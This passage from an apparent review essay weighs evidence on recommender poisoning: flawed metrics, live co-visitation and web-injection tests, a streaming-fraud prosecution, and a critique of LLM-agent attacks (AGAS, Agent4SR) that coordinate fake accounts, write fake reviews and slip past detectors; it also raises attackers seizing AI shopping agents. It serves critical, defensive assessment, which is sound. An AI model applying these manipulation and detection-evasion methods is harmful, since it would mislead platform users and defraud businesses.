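| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 20.3% | 0.133 |

Simulated attacks had produced prediction shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 stars, so the effect of the real spam was at least three times smaller. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this effect is too small to promote or demote a product. That seems plausible for most products, since even shifts of about one point usually failed to bring the target into the top ten in the crawling experiment described earlier. The result is more striking because the spammer population on Yelp was several times larger than the 1% to 5% in most attack papers.

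The labels are far from perfect, however. An honest positive review can be unhelpful because it is badly written, and a careful fake can collect helpful votes or get past Yelp's filter. The "clean" data probably contain some fake reviews, and the "spam" includes some honest ones. Both errors make the two training sets more alike, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

A bigger problem is that these reviewers were presumably trying to influence shoppers, and an attack on a recommender would look very different. The four datasets contain only 1.2 to 1.9 ratings per user, so most accounts have few or no filler items to link the product to other people's tastes. The spam is also spread across many products. The beauty data have about 5,500 spammers and 29,000 products, or roughly one spammer for every five products. In a simulation with the same number of fake accounts, all 5,500 would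 rate the same target. The comparison shows that ordinary review spam does little to a recommender, but it can't show how much effect a coordinated attack would have.

The average shift can also be small when a few products are seriously affected. If 90 products don't move and ten each gain a full star, the average shift is 0.1 stars. The paper doesn't show how the shifts varied between products, but it does show differences between users. Spam worsened recommendations for 26.6% of genuine users in the restaurant data and 0.7% in the beauty data, by the paper's measure of prediction error.

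*An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, a 2021 follow-up by the same researchers, extended the test to five recommenders. The prediction shift for products with at least one spam review was again small, at 0.087 to 0.160. This figure averages absolute changes, so upward and downward shifts couldn't cancel out, and random differences between two training runs would add to it. The true effect of the spam could therefore be even smaller.

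The follow-up also reports the hit ratio, which is how often products with spam reviews appeared in top-five lists. Across all 20 combinations of data and recommender, the hit ratios with and without spam differed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. For one recommender on the beauty data, the ratio was 0.00023 with spam and 0.00024 without. Some of these differences are statistically significant, but with more than 100,000 users, even a difference too small for anyone to notice can be statistically significant.

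Here too, users differed more than the averages show. On the Amazon data, the harm fell mainly on the 25% to 29% of genuine users whose ratings disagreed with the majority's. The follow-up shows that the result holds for more recommenders, but it isn't an independent check of the spam labels because it uses the same four datasets and nearly the same labels as the original.

### When the attack is weaker than it could be

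The problems so far mostly concern how researchers measure an attack, but the attack itself can also be poor. *Spattack* describes earlier attacks as generally having limited effectiveness, though researchers introducing a new attack have an obvious incentive to say so. Tang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this limited effectiveness.

To improve a fake profile, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the fake data $\hat X$ would change the adversarial loss. By the chain rule, the answer has two parts:

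$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the fake data on the predictions, with the model's parameters held fixed. The second is the effect through training, which the earlier optimized attacks left out.

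Suppose a very simple recommender learns one number $\theta$, the target's average score, from ten real scores of zero and one fake score $x$. Training gives $\theta = x/11$, and the model predicts $\theta$ for everyone, so each additional point of $x$ raises everyone's prediction by 1/11 after retraining. But the first term is zero, because it is calculated with $\theta$ held fixed and the prediction rule contains only $\theta$. An attacker who used only that term would wrongly conclude that the fake score doesn't matter.

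The gradient is also zero for WRMF if the attacker trains it by gradient descent, because the predictions depend on the user and item vectors and not directly on the ratings. Li and colleagues' method avoided this by training with alternating least squares, which computes the item vectors from the ratings with a formula, so the predictions depend directly on the fake ratings. But the calculation still treats the user vectors as constants, although retraining would change them too.

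Including the second term requires the attacker to save the surrogate's parameters at each training step and work backwards through them, so memory and computing time grow with the number of steps. Tang and colleagues therefore worked backwards through only the last tenth of training in their Gowalla experiments, and even their attack may fall short of the best possible one.

The more exact calculation doesn't always produce a stronger attack. With ItemAE as the surrogate, tracing some training steps clearly improved the attack on synthetic data, but tracing all 100 worked less well than tracing fewer. On Gowalla, the ItemAE attack with the additional calculation mostly transferred no better than the one without it. Tang and colleagues suspect that a slightly inaccurate gradient can help the search escape from poor solutions. The flaw in earlier attacks could have affected their published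 hit ratios a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model.

### Whether the errors cancel out

| Feature of the experiment | Likely effect on the apparent threat |
|---|---|
| Multiple of a baseline near zero | Overstates it |
| Any of several targets counts as a hit | Overstates it for a single item |
| K larger than the number of items people see | Overstates it |
| No fake-account detection | Overstates it |
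| Incomplete gradient | Usually understates it |
| Average over many products or users | Understates the harm to the worst affected |
| Removal of inactive users | Could do either, probably understates it |
| Few runs or few targets | Could do either |

Readers can correct some of these problems themselves. They can convert a multiple into a gain in percentage points if the paper gives the baseline, and choose the result with the most suitable K. But they can't work out from a published table how much better a stronger attack would have done, or how the filtered-out users would have responded.

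Nobody has measured the combined effect of these problems, so it isn't clear whether published success rates are too high or too low overall. Headline multiples, however, nearly always exaggerate the effect of an attack on an obscure item. To assess the other figures, researchers would need to run old and improved attacks on the same unfiltered data, using several sets of targets, with a detector both on and off.

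## Comparing the assumptions with manipulation of live platforms

The attacks discussed so far ran on stored datasets, with a recommender that the researchers trained themselves. A few researchers have tried to manipulate working websites, and court documents describe how one man defrauded several streaming services for years. These cases show how much knowledge and time, and how many accounts, a real manipulator needed. In most of them, however, the outcome measured was narrower than a hit ratio.

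### False joint views

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked recommenders that count how often people visit two items one after the other. A site of this kind stores the number of views $w_i$ for each item and the number of joint visits $w_{ij}$ for each pair. When someone opens item $i$, it lists the items with the highest similarity,

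$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)},$$

as long as they also have some minimum number of views. For YouTube, they took $f$ to be the product of the two view counts.

Suppose an attacker wants a target video with 100 views to appear next to another video, which the literature calls the anchor. The lowest-ranked video in the anchor's list has 50,000 views and 500 joint visits with the anchor. The anchor's view count affects all candidates equally, so the ranking depends on each candidate's joint visits divided by its views, $w_{ij}/w_j$, which is 1% for the lowest-ranked video. Two fake joint visits would raise the target's ratio to 2/102, or about 2%, and put it ahead. The minimum view count is a bigger obstacle, because if the site requires 1,000 views, the attacker has to add 900 before the target can appear.

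The attacker adds a joint visit by opening both pages in the same browser session, and can do this repeatedly instead of registering many accounts. The account prices estimated earlier therefore apply only if the site ignores visitors who haven't logged in. Yang and colleagues suggest ignoring those visitors as a defence, along with CAPTCHAs.

They considered three levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example |
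|---|---|---|
| High | All joint visits and the minimum view count | An insider |
| Medium | Displayed recommendations and each item's popularity | An outsider on YouTube |
| Low | Displayed recommendations only | An outsider on Amazon or eBay |

Attackers at the lower levels can estimate the data they lack. For example, they can upload a new item as a probe and add joint visits with an existing item until the probe appears in that item's list. The number of visits needed indicates how strongly the other listed items are linked to the existing item. To make such estimates harder, Yang and colleagues suggest that sites round their view counts, for example by showing "3500+" instead of 3,827.

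The researchers tested the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They chose anchors, inserted joint visits, waited 48 to 72 hours and checked the recommendations. They repeated this for about 21 days, which allows roughly seven to ten rounds, and concluded that the attack was feasible and effective on real services. A later study that included two of the same sites had much less success.

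### Using other people's browsers

An attacker can also make real users generate the visits. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, built web pages with hidden code that made a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon, which then recorded videos, searches or products that the visitor had never chosen. On YouTube, one request registered the start of a video and a second registered a long viewing time.

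With new YouTube accounts, the attack worked for all 100 channels tested. Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw at least one promoted video beside each of the three videos they watched afterwards. On Amazon, the attack got best-selling products onto the homepage about 78% of the time, but it worked less well for obscure products, which had few links to others.

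Each of these attacks changed only one person's recommendations, so they aren't poisoning in the sense used here. In a part of the study that comes closer, Xing and colleagues uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch them in sequence, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views. That was enough for YouTube to link them and recommend one to accounts that had the other in their history. The small number isn't surprising, because hardly anyone else had watched either video. Linking a new video to a popular one would probably take more views.

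Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied attackers who control a Wi-Fi hotspot, a router or a proxy server. Such an attacker can insert code into any unencrypted page that passes through, and the code quietly opens the target's page in the visitor's browser. For ethical reasons, they didn't insert code into strangers' pages. They tested joint visits with an automated script that varied its timing and hid its internet address.

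They first collected public information about each site's items, such as titles, view counts and recommendation lists, and used it to choose a similar anchor for each target. The script then visited each anchor and target pair for a week, or two weeks in the logged-in test on 360 App Market, a Chinese app store.

| Platform | Pairs in each test | Target listed for everyone after anonymous visits | Target listed for the account that made the visits |
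|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 50 | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao | 50 | 30% | 44% |
| YouTube | 100 | 7% | 68% |
| Yelp | 50 | 0% | 4% |

The anonymous visits are the better comparison for poisoning because they changed the list for all visitors. The results range from 41 successes in 50 attempts to none, so a success on one live platform is weak evidence that an attack would work on another. The failure on Yelp contrasts with the broad conclusion that Yang and colleagues drew two years earlier. Yelp might have changed since then, but the methods also differed, because Yang and colleagues used optimization to choose anchors and decide how many visits each needed.

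The experiment lacks a control group. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues confirmed beforehand that no target was already in its anchor's list, but they don't report how many similar pairs would have become linked in a week without fake visits. Recommendation lists change constantly, so some of the seven successes on YouTube could be coincidences, though coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for success with 41 of 50 apps.

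The successful YouTube anchors were also fairly small, averaging 75,700 views compared with 2.43 million for all the anchors. A place in an anchor's list reaches only that video's future viewers, but this could still help someone with a new channel, especially since the effort seems to have been modest. Each joint visit took about five minutes, including the pause before the next one, so a single machine could have made around 2,000 in the week, or 20 per pair. The paper doesn't give the actual number of visits.

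In a separate test, the researchers used nine registered accounts to like and comment on both videos in each of 100 pairs. Fifteen of the targets then appeared in their anchors' lists for all users. The researchers describe this as much more effective than anonymous visits, which worked for 7 out of 100, although the difference could be due to chance.

Nine accounts are fewer than one in 100 million of YouTube's users. If even some of the 15 successes were real, an attacker who only wants a place beside one video needs far fewer accounts than the 1% that *IndirectAD* describes as typical. None of these researchers tried to reach a large share of users.

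### What has changed since these tests

All three studies are now mainly of historical interest. Web injection needs unencrypted pages. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues considered encryption still relatively uncommon when they wrote their paper, but most websites now use it. The 2013 method has also become harder because, since 2020, major browsers have restricted when one site can trigger requests that carry another site's login cookies. That method worked on Amazon because Amazon stored a visitor's latest searches and product views in browser cookies, and Amazon may no longer build its homepage from them.

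YouTube's recommender has changed too. Xing and colleagues relied on a 2010 description in which joint visits were central. The current system relies mainly on the signals described earlier, such as watch history. An anonymous two-minute visit therefore probably has less influence, and the same attack may succeed less than 7% of the time today.

Other changes help the attacker. Yang and colleagues had to wait two or three days to see the result of each round. On a recommender that learns from new activity within an hour, as Yandex Music's does, the same three weeks would allow about 500 rounds. Attackers could also still get real people to generate the traffic after these tests. Kuchhal and Li (2022) studied a scheme that used visitors to 123Movies, a free film-streaming site, to inflate the YouTube view counts of hundreds of thousands of videos from tens of thousands of channels. But most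 of the videos they tracked eventually lost a substantial number of views, sometimes within a week, presumably because YouTube detected the abuse.

### Fraud that raises counts or royalties

Kuchhal and Li's study shows that someone inflated view counts on a large scale, but not that YouTube then recommended the videos more often. The evidence for most documented abuse has the same limitation. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), a study of how YouTube corrects its view counts, treats the effect of fake views on a video's success as an open question. It also cites an experiment by Marciel and colleagues, who inflated the views on their own channels and found that YouTube paid for almost all the fake ones. YouTube detected fake views more accurately on videos that didn't earn money. A platform can therefore treat the same fake view differently in different systems, so removing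 it from the public count doesn't show that the recommender ignored it.

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes three early incidents, only one of which concerns product recommendations. In 2001, Sony Pictures admitted promoting films with quotes from critics who didn't exist, which was false advertising and involved no recommendation algorithm. Some eBay users bought positive feedback to improve their reputations, which affected a trust score. In the third example, Amazon had found its recommenders open to some abuse on at least two occasions. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts or the size of the effect for any of these incidents.

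The prosecution of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, provides much better figures. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he used automated accounts to play songs he owned on services including Spotify, Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube Music from about 2017 to 2024. Each play earned a small royalty.

In October 2017, Smith calculated that he had 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the US and abroad to fill in the registration forms. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his accounts generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. At the 2017 rate per account, that would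 take about 4,200 accounts playing all month.

One person with paid helpers could therefore run thousands of accounts at once, which supports the larger account budgets in attack papers. But 10,000 accounts is only 0.01% of a service with 100 million listeners, and Smith spread his over several services. The share of plays would be larger than the share of accounts. If an ordinary listener plays 20 songs a day, 10,000 accounts playing at Smith's rate would supply about 0.3% of all plays.

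From about 2020 to 2023, Smith put $1.3 million onto debit cards in false names and used the cards to pay for his accounts' subscriptions. That is roughly $130 for each of 10,000 accounts, whereas verifying an account by phone costs a few cents.

Smith spread streams over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that none would stand out, whereas a poisoning attack concentrates activity on one target. In 2019 he told an accomplice, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." Most detectors in attack papers look for suspicious users, but his remark suggests that streaming services also watched for suspicious songs, which would make it harder to promote a single item.

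In March 2018, a distributor warned Smith about suspicious streams. Later that year, it planned to remove his releases after several streaming services reported abuse. In March 2019, one of the services concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied everything, and the scheme continued for about five more years.

There is little reason to think that Smith's accounts changed what real listeners heard. Their profiles had no useful filler items, because accounts that play only his songs link those songs to each other but not to anything popular. The streams might have influenced a recommender that favours songs with many plays, but Smith deliberately kept each song's play count low. The charges concern stolen royalties, which he could collect without his songs being recommended to anyone.

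Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The maximum was five years (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, and Smith agreed to return $8 million (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). This was the first US conviction of a streaming fraudster, though Denmark had already prosecuted one. An industry group told the court that people who manipulate streams see little legal risk.

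The next table compares the cases with the best documentation.

| Case | What the manipulator knew | Accounts | Duration | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Displayed recommendations, sometimes view counts | Repeated visits instead of many accounts | About 21 days | Whether visitors would see the target |
| Xing and colleagues, YouTube volunteers | A published description of the recommender | 22 real users' accounts | Three viewings after the attack | Recommendations to those users |
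| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, anonymous visits | Public information about items | None | One week | Recommendations beside one item, for everyone |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, likes and comments | Public information about items | 9 | Not reported | Recommendations beside one item, for everyone |
| Smith | How to avoid fraud checks | 1,040 in 2017, later up to 10,000 | About seven years | Streams and royalties |

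None of these manipulators had the platform's rating matrix or a copy of its model, and none controlled close to 1% of its users. The usual research assumptions are therefore stronger than some kinds of manipulation require. But these cases can't confirm the high hit ratios in attack papers, because nobody measured how many of a platform's users saw the target item.

### Why there is so little public evidence

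Ethical limits keep live tests small. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a private router and a few accounts of their own, and they didn't post fake reviews on Yelp because these could have misled customers. They suspect that reviews would have worked better than visits, so Yelp may be less resistant than their result suggests. Xing and colleagues avoided false purchases on Amazon and promoted only one channel to their volunteers. *Reverse Attack* ran its attacks offline for the same reason. Researchers can't responsibly add a million fake users to a shop, so public tests will tend to miss effects that only a large attack can produce.

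A platform that discovers a group of fake accounts could measure their effect by training its recommender with and without their data and counting how many real users' recommendations change. But it has little reason to publish the result, which might embarrass the company and help the next attacker. Outsiders can see that a video gained or lost views, but they usually can't tell why the recommender chose it.

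Platforms may also fail to notice attacks. Lam and Riedl, whose research group ran the MovieLens film recommender, worried that their own system might already be under successful attack. A site that monitors only its average prediction error could easily miss one. On a site with 3,700 films, an attack that raises every user's predicted rating for one film by a full star changes the average error across all predictions by less than 0.0003 stars.

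The cases that become public are unlikely to be typical. Royalty fraud leaves investigators a record of payments to a particular person. A seller whose product rises in the recommendations receives more orders, which look like ordinary sales.

### What the missing cases can show

None of the documented abuse above involves fake profiles optimized by the methods in attack papers. How much this tells us depends on how likely such an attack would be to become public. If there have been $n$ attacks and each independently has a probability $p$ of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public case is

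$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the chance that an attack becomes public, $p$, is one in 1,000. With 100 attacks, there is a 90% chance that none becomes public, so the lack of public cases would be almost no evidence against there being that many. With 10,000 attacks, the chance is less than 0.01%, so the lack of cases would be strong evidence against that many. But if $p$ is one in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that even 10,000 attacks would all stay hidden. Nobody outside the platforms has a good estimate of $p$. It is probably higher for large, clumsy campaigns than for small, careful ones, so the lack of public cases is better evidence against large, clumsy campaigns.

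Optimized attacks might work even if they are rare. Smith made millions by playing songs on repeat, and sellers can buy reviews that influence shoppers directly. People with such simple options have little reason to build a surrogate model. That could change if platforms got better at stopping the simple methods.

Undetected attacks are possible, but claiming that they are common requires positive evidence, such as a platform's internal investigation or a group of fake accounts whose removal measurably changed other users' recommendations.

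## Assessing a 2026 attack paper from start to finish

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, describe AGAS, an attack in which a language model directs a group of fake accounts and changes the plan as the recommender responds. They call it a black-box attack and report hit ratios about three times those of earlier attacks.

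In each round of the attack, a program called the coordinator gives every fake account one of four roles. Profilers rate a few ordinary items to test how the recommender reacts, camouflageurs rate ordinary items to look normal, snipers promote the target, and inactive accounts do nothing. If rating the target directly improves its rank, the coordinator treats the recommender as something like matrix factorization and continues with direct ratings. Otherwise it treats the recommender as graph-based, and the snipers rate "bridge items" that link the target to real users. When the platform seems to ignore the fake ratings, the coordinator slows down or swaps accounts. After up to 18 rounds, the researchers add all the fake ratings to the real data and train the victim recommender from scratch.

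The table applies the checks from the earlier sections. Its last column assumes a platform with 10 million users.

| Check | Stated | Left out | With 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' data | Attacker can't see test users' identities or held-out interactions | Whether the attacker sees the other ratings | Histories of the target's real users, at least for bridge items |
| Model knowledge | No parameters, gradients or training procedure | Which recommender supplied the feedback | Same requirement |
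| Fake accounts | 0.5–3% in one test | Number in the main results | 50,000–300,000 |
| Ratings per account | Equal limits for the agent-based attacks | The limit itself | 2.5–15 million ratings at 50 each |
| Feedback | Lists shown to the attacker's own accounts, 18 rounds | Whether the model retrains between rounds | 18 hours to 18 months |
| Survival | Fake data from every round count | Any removal of accounts | Depends on the wait |
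| Victims | 11 models that learn user and item vectors | Separate retrieval, ranking and filtering stages | Probably several stages |
| Detectors | Five, using ratings | Share of fake profiles in the test | Also payment, device and sign-in records |

### What the attacker has to see

The threat model rules out access to the recommender's internals but doesn't specify whether the attacker can see the rating matrix. The published algorithm takes the full matrix as an input, possibly only because the experiment needs real data to add the fake rows to. But the coordinator ranks bridge items by how often real users connected to the target have rated them, which requires some of those users' histories.

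This may not take much data, because an obscure product has few real users. On a site with public ratings, a small crawl might be enough, even if the site has 10 million users. On a site that trains on private clicks, the attacker would have to do without bridge items. Removing them weakened the attack more against two graph-based victim models than against NeuMF, so the missing data would matter most for attacks on graph-based recommenders.

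### Feedback from the attacker's own accounts

AGAS uses more realistic feedback than an attack that measures its success on the test users. The coordinator receives only the recommendations shown to its own accounts, usually accounts that haven't rated the target.

The idea is older than AGAS. In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), which introduced CopyAttack, Fan, Ma and colleagues gave the attacker 50 "pretend users" and checked their recommendations after every three injected profiles, up to a limit of 30. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) uses the same kind of feedback. But Fan and colleagues kept the victim fixed after its initial training, so they never tested whether the attack would survive retraining. Nguyen and colleagues retrain the victim before measuring the final result. They also let the attack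 respond to signs that the platform is suppressing it, which most earlier attacks do not account for.

Two parts of this feedback are still hard to reproduce on a real site. The coordinator tracks the target's average rank, but a user can see an item's rank only if the item is in the displayed list. On MovieLens 100K, unpopular targets appeared in about 0.2% of top-ten lists before the attack. Even an attacker with 28 accounts, or 3% of the users, would expect to see the target only 0.05 times across all their lists. Almost every early round would look the same whether the target had moved from 1,500th place to 200th or hadn't moved at all. To see the difference, the attacker would need a site that displays very long lists.

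The coordinator also uses the share of its actions that the platform accepts. But the platform may accept a rating and still leave it out of the training data, so the attacker may be unable to tell which accepted ratings are used in training. Nguyen and colleagues don't say what in their offline experiments rejected or discounted ratings.

### What 18 rounds would demand

AGAS takes about 24 minutes, or 80 seconds a round. The paper's formula for the attack's computation includes querying the recommender but not retraining it. A graph-based model can pass new ratings through its network without retraining, but ordinary matrix factorization produces the same recommendations until its vectors are updated. On a live platform, the attacker would have to wait for an update after each round.

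The next table shows how long that would take and how many of the original accounts would be left. One column uses the removal rate from the earlier example, half of the accounts every ten days. The other assumes half every 35 days, close to the average in the NATO experiment.

| Time between updates | Wait for 18 rounds | Left if half go every 10 days | Left if half go every 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|
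| 1 hour | 18 hours | 95% | 99% |
| 1 day | 18 days | 29% | 70% |
| 1 week | 18 weeks | 0.02% | 8% |
| 1 month | 18 months | None | Almost none |

With daily updates and the faster removal rate, an attacker who wants 50,000 accounts in the last round would have to start with about 174,000. With weekly updates, the attack would need a constant supply of new accounts. AGAS can replace a suspicious account, but only with a rested one from the same pool. These figures probably overstate the losses over the longer waits, since removals seem to slow after the first few weeks. But even if the platform kept training on removed accounts' ratings, the coordinator would lose the accounts it was using for feedback.

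AGAS therefore fits a platform that updates hourly much better than one that updates monthly. A shorter attack might work on slower platforms, since the hit ratio rises with each round.

### How many accounts the experiment used

Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack the same number of fake users in the main comparison, but they don't report that number or the sizes of their datasets after any filtering.

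AGAS's language model used tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to get a target into the top ten. On the full Netflix Prize data, 0.5% of users would be about 2,400 accounts. If each account acted in only one round, even 100,000 tokens would leave about 40 per account, which is very little for an agent that has to consult its memory and choose an item. The experiment therefore probably used a much smaller sample of Netflix users, or far fewer accounts.

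The cost model estimates that 50,000 surviving profiles on the 10-million-user platform would cost about $18,000 if clicks are enough and $4.3 million if each account has to make two purchases. It assumes that half the accounts survive, so a long campaign would cost more.

### The reported gains

These are some of the HR@10 results for unpopular targets. The victims are two versions of matrix factorization, MF and GMF.

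| Data and victim | No attack | Random attack | Best earlier attack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, MF | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0136 | 0.0400 |
| MovieLens 1M, GMF | 0.0009 | 0.0024 | 0.0088 | 0.0226 |
| Amazon, MF | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0058 | 0.0161 |
| Tag Genome 2021, GMF | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0029 | 0.0082 |
| Netflix, MF | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0063 | 0.0182 |

On MovieLens 100K, AGAS raised the hit ratio by 3.8 percentage points, or about 36 more users if the test covered all 943. An average film in that dataset appears in 0.6% of top-ten lists, so the attack put an unpopular film in almost seven times as many lists as an average one. The same gain on the larger platform would reach about 380,000 more people, but the experiment does not show that the attack would work as well there.

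The random attack achieved only 5% to 7% of AGAS's gain in these five tests, but over 60% of the best attack's gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment with partial data. If the new results are right, careful attack design matters much more than the older experiments suggested.

Another test in the same paper casts doubt on the size of AGAS's lead. Nguyen and colleagues ran AGAS and two earlier agent-based attacks with the same underlying language model, and repeated this for six models. AGAS beat the better rival by only 17% to 20%. With GPT-5.1, for example, the scores were 0.0406 and 0.0345. One of the rivals, AgentSA, scored 0.0178 even with the smallest model, higher than any of its results in the main comparison. The paper doesn't specify the dataset, victim or targets for this test. Easier targets could explain the rivals' better scores, but AGAS's best scores are about the same in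 both comparisons.

In the main comparison, AGAS's listed percentage improvement over the best earlier attack also doesn't match the reported hit ratios for nine of the ten matrix-factorization and neural victim models. The discrepancies range from 6 to 16 percentage points. None of these errors would change the ranking, but a reviewer should ask for the underlying results.

### Detectors that do worse than guessing

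The five detectors caught most fake profiles from three earlier attacks but performed badly against AGAS. On MovieLens 100K, one called BaseDetect had an accuracy of 38.5%. It caught 34.5% of the fake profiles (its recall), and 36% of the profiles it flagged were fake (its precision). With accuracy $A$, recall $r$ and precision $q$, the share of fake profiles in the test must have been

$$p=\frac{1-A}{1-2r+r/q},$$

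which comes to about 48%. The other four detectors give between 48% and 54% on the same data. The attack itself used at most 3% fake users in the only test that reports a budget, so the detection test must have used a very different mixture. For the earlier attacks, the formula gives shares between about 30% and 46%, so the detectors didn't face the same mixture each time either.

The same figures imply that BaseDetect flagged 58% of real users but only 34.5% of fake ones. Reversing all its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 61.5%. Across all five detectors and five datasets, accuracy against AGAS was between 33% and 40%, so reversing the verdicts would always help. The fake profiles apparently differ from real ones, but in the opposite direction from the one the detectors flag. A platform that had identified a few AGAS accounts might be able to train a detector to find the rest.

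On a platform with 10 million users, BaseDetect would flag about 5.8 million real customers, so no company would use it with those settings. The test shows only that these detectors, as configured, fail against AGAS, not that AGAS is hard to detect.

### What language models make cheaper

AgentSA, the rival attack in that comparison, was originally called Agent4SR. Gu, Liu and colleagues described it in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), where they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate customers who would plausibly like the target. The new name appears in the published version, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026).

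The language model uses the target's title and category to generate simulated customers, each with an age, an occupation and interests. It then checks that each one would want the product and picks a varied set of those who would. Each chosen customer looks through batches of items, selects some, rates them and writes reviews. The reviews of filler items also mention features those items share with the target. If the target is a computer screen, for example, a review of a game controller might call it an immersive "peripheral device".

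The attacker needs neither the rating matrix nor any feedback from the recommender, which makes this one of the more realistic threat models on data access. The experiment used one year of Amazon data for each of three categories, with fake users equal to 5% of real users by default. The table compares the attack's HR@10 with that of the best competing attack, averaged over ten random targets. NeuNMF is a neural version of matrix factorization that uses only ratings. The dual-tower model also uses reviews, and the results shown are for the version that combines reviews with the other data early.

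| Data | Real users | Fake users | NeuNMF: best competitor | NeuNMF: Agent4SR | Dual-tower: best competitor | Dual-tower: Agent4SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 3,441 | 172 | 0.0438 | 0.0548 | 0.0074 | 0.0112 |
| Automotive | 2,700 | 135 | 0.0142 | 0.0225 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |
| Pet supplies | 880 | 44 | 0.1575 | 0.1885 | 0.0232 | 0.0269 |

The advantage is fairly consistent but often small. On the book data with the dual-tower model, it is about 13 people for 172 fake accounts. On the pet data with another victim model, Agent4SR lost to a simple rule-based attack, scoring 0.0934 against 0.1160. Gu and colleagues don't report hit ratios without an attack, so the low scores are hard to interpret. An average automotive item would appear in 0.32% of top-ten lists without an attack, which is exactly Agent4SR's score on the dual-tower model.

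The reviews helped the attack on this model. Without them, the hit ratio on the book data fell from 0.0112 to 0.0072. Against a second model that combines the reviews later, it fell only from 0.0063 to 0.0058, a difference of about two people.

Writing the profiles would cost little. The average user in the book data has 12 interactions. Assuming each interaction takes 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, a profile costs about 2.4 cents. Twelve human-written comments would cost €0.60 at the price quoted earlier of €10 for 200, but that price includes the accounts that post them. The savings are small compared with an attacker's other costs.

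| Cost | Effect of language models |
|---|---|
| Inventing customers and writing reviews | Falls to a few cents per profile |
| Choosing believable filler items | Falls, and may no longer require real users' histories |
| Operating the accounts | Probably falls as software replaces paid helpers |
| Replacing removed accounts | Could fall if the profiles are harder to detect |
| Phone verification | Still about 13 to 57 cents per account |
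| Purchases | Still about $43 for the two in the earlier example |
| Waiting for the model to update | No change |

The effect on removals is the most uncertain. Two detectors did worst against the simulated customers, but both use ratings, and Gu and colleagues did not study the detection of machine-written reviews. Convincing reviews also wouldn't stop a platform from linking 172 accounts that share a phone supplier or a payment card.

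Gu and colleagues limited the data to one year because of the price of using the language model. One run over all three datasets and ten targets would need about 3,500 simulated customers, so a researcher repeating many tests can spend more on generated text than an attacker with a single target.

Some websites now let AI agents rate, review and buy things on a customer's behalf. Nguyen and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could take control of such agents, which would change the table more. The attacker would get established accounts with real purchase histories and avoid most of the cost of verification. The researchers don't test this or estimate how many agents an attacker could recruit.

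### A form for authors and reviewers

Some researchers already separate the kinds of access an attack needs. *AlignPoison* lists data injection, queries and catalogue access separately. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing attacks on machine learning, has separate columns for training data, surrogate data, feedback and how often the model retrains. The form below adds the numbers needed for a recommender. An author can fill in the middle column, and a reviewer the last one for a particular platform.

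| Item | In the experiment | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | Number after filtering | Number in one training update |
| Data access | Signals and share of the matrix the attacker sees | Which signals are public, and how many requests it takes to collect them |
| Model knowledge | Family, architecture, hyperparameters, weights: known, guessed or unknown | What the company has published |
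| Feedback | Whose recommendations the attacker sees, and how far down the list | What an ordinary account can see |
| Fake accounts | Number and percentage for every result | Number needed for the attacker's goal |
| Activity | Interactions per account, and their type | Price of each interaction |
| Time | Rounds, and model updates between them | Total wait |
| Survival | Share of accounts and data left at the last training | Measured removal rate, and whether old data stay |
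| Victim | Single model or several stages, retrained or updated | Stages the target must pass |
| Target | Popularity, and number of targets per hit | Popularity of the attacker's item |
| Result | HR@K with no attack, a random attack and this attack, with the spread over runs | Additional people reached, at the K that users see |
| Detection | Share of fake profiles in the test, and of real users flagged | Other records the platform holds |

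The reviewer needs to ask the author about any empty cell in the middle column. Where the two columns differ, the reviewer has to decide whether the difference would stop the attack, make it more expensive or have little effect.

### Two errors of judgement

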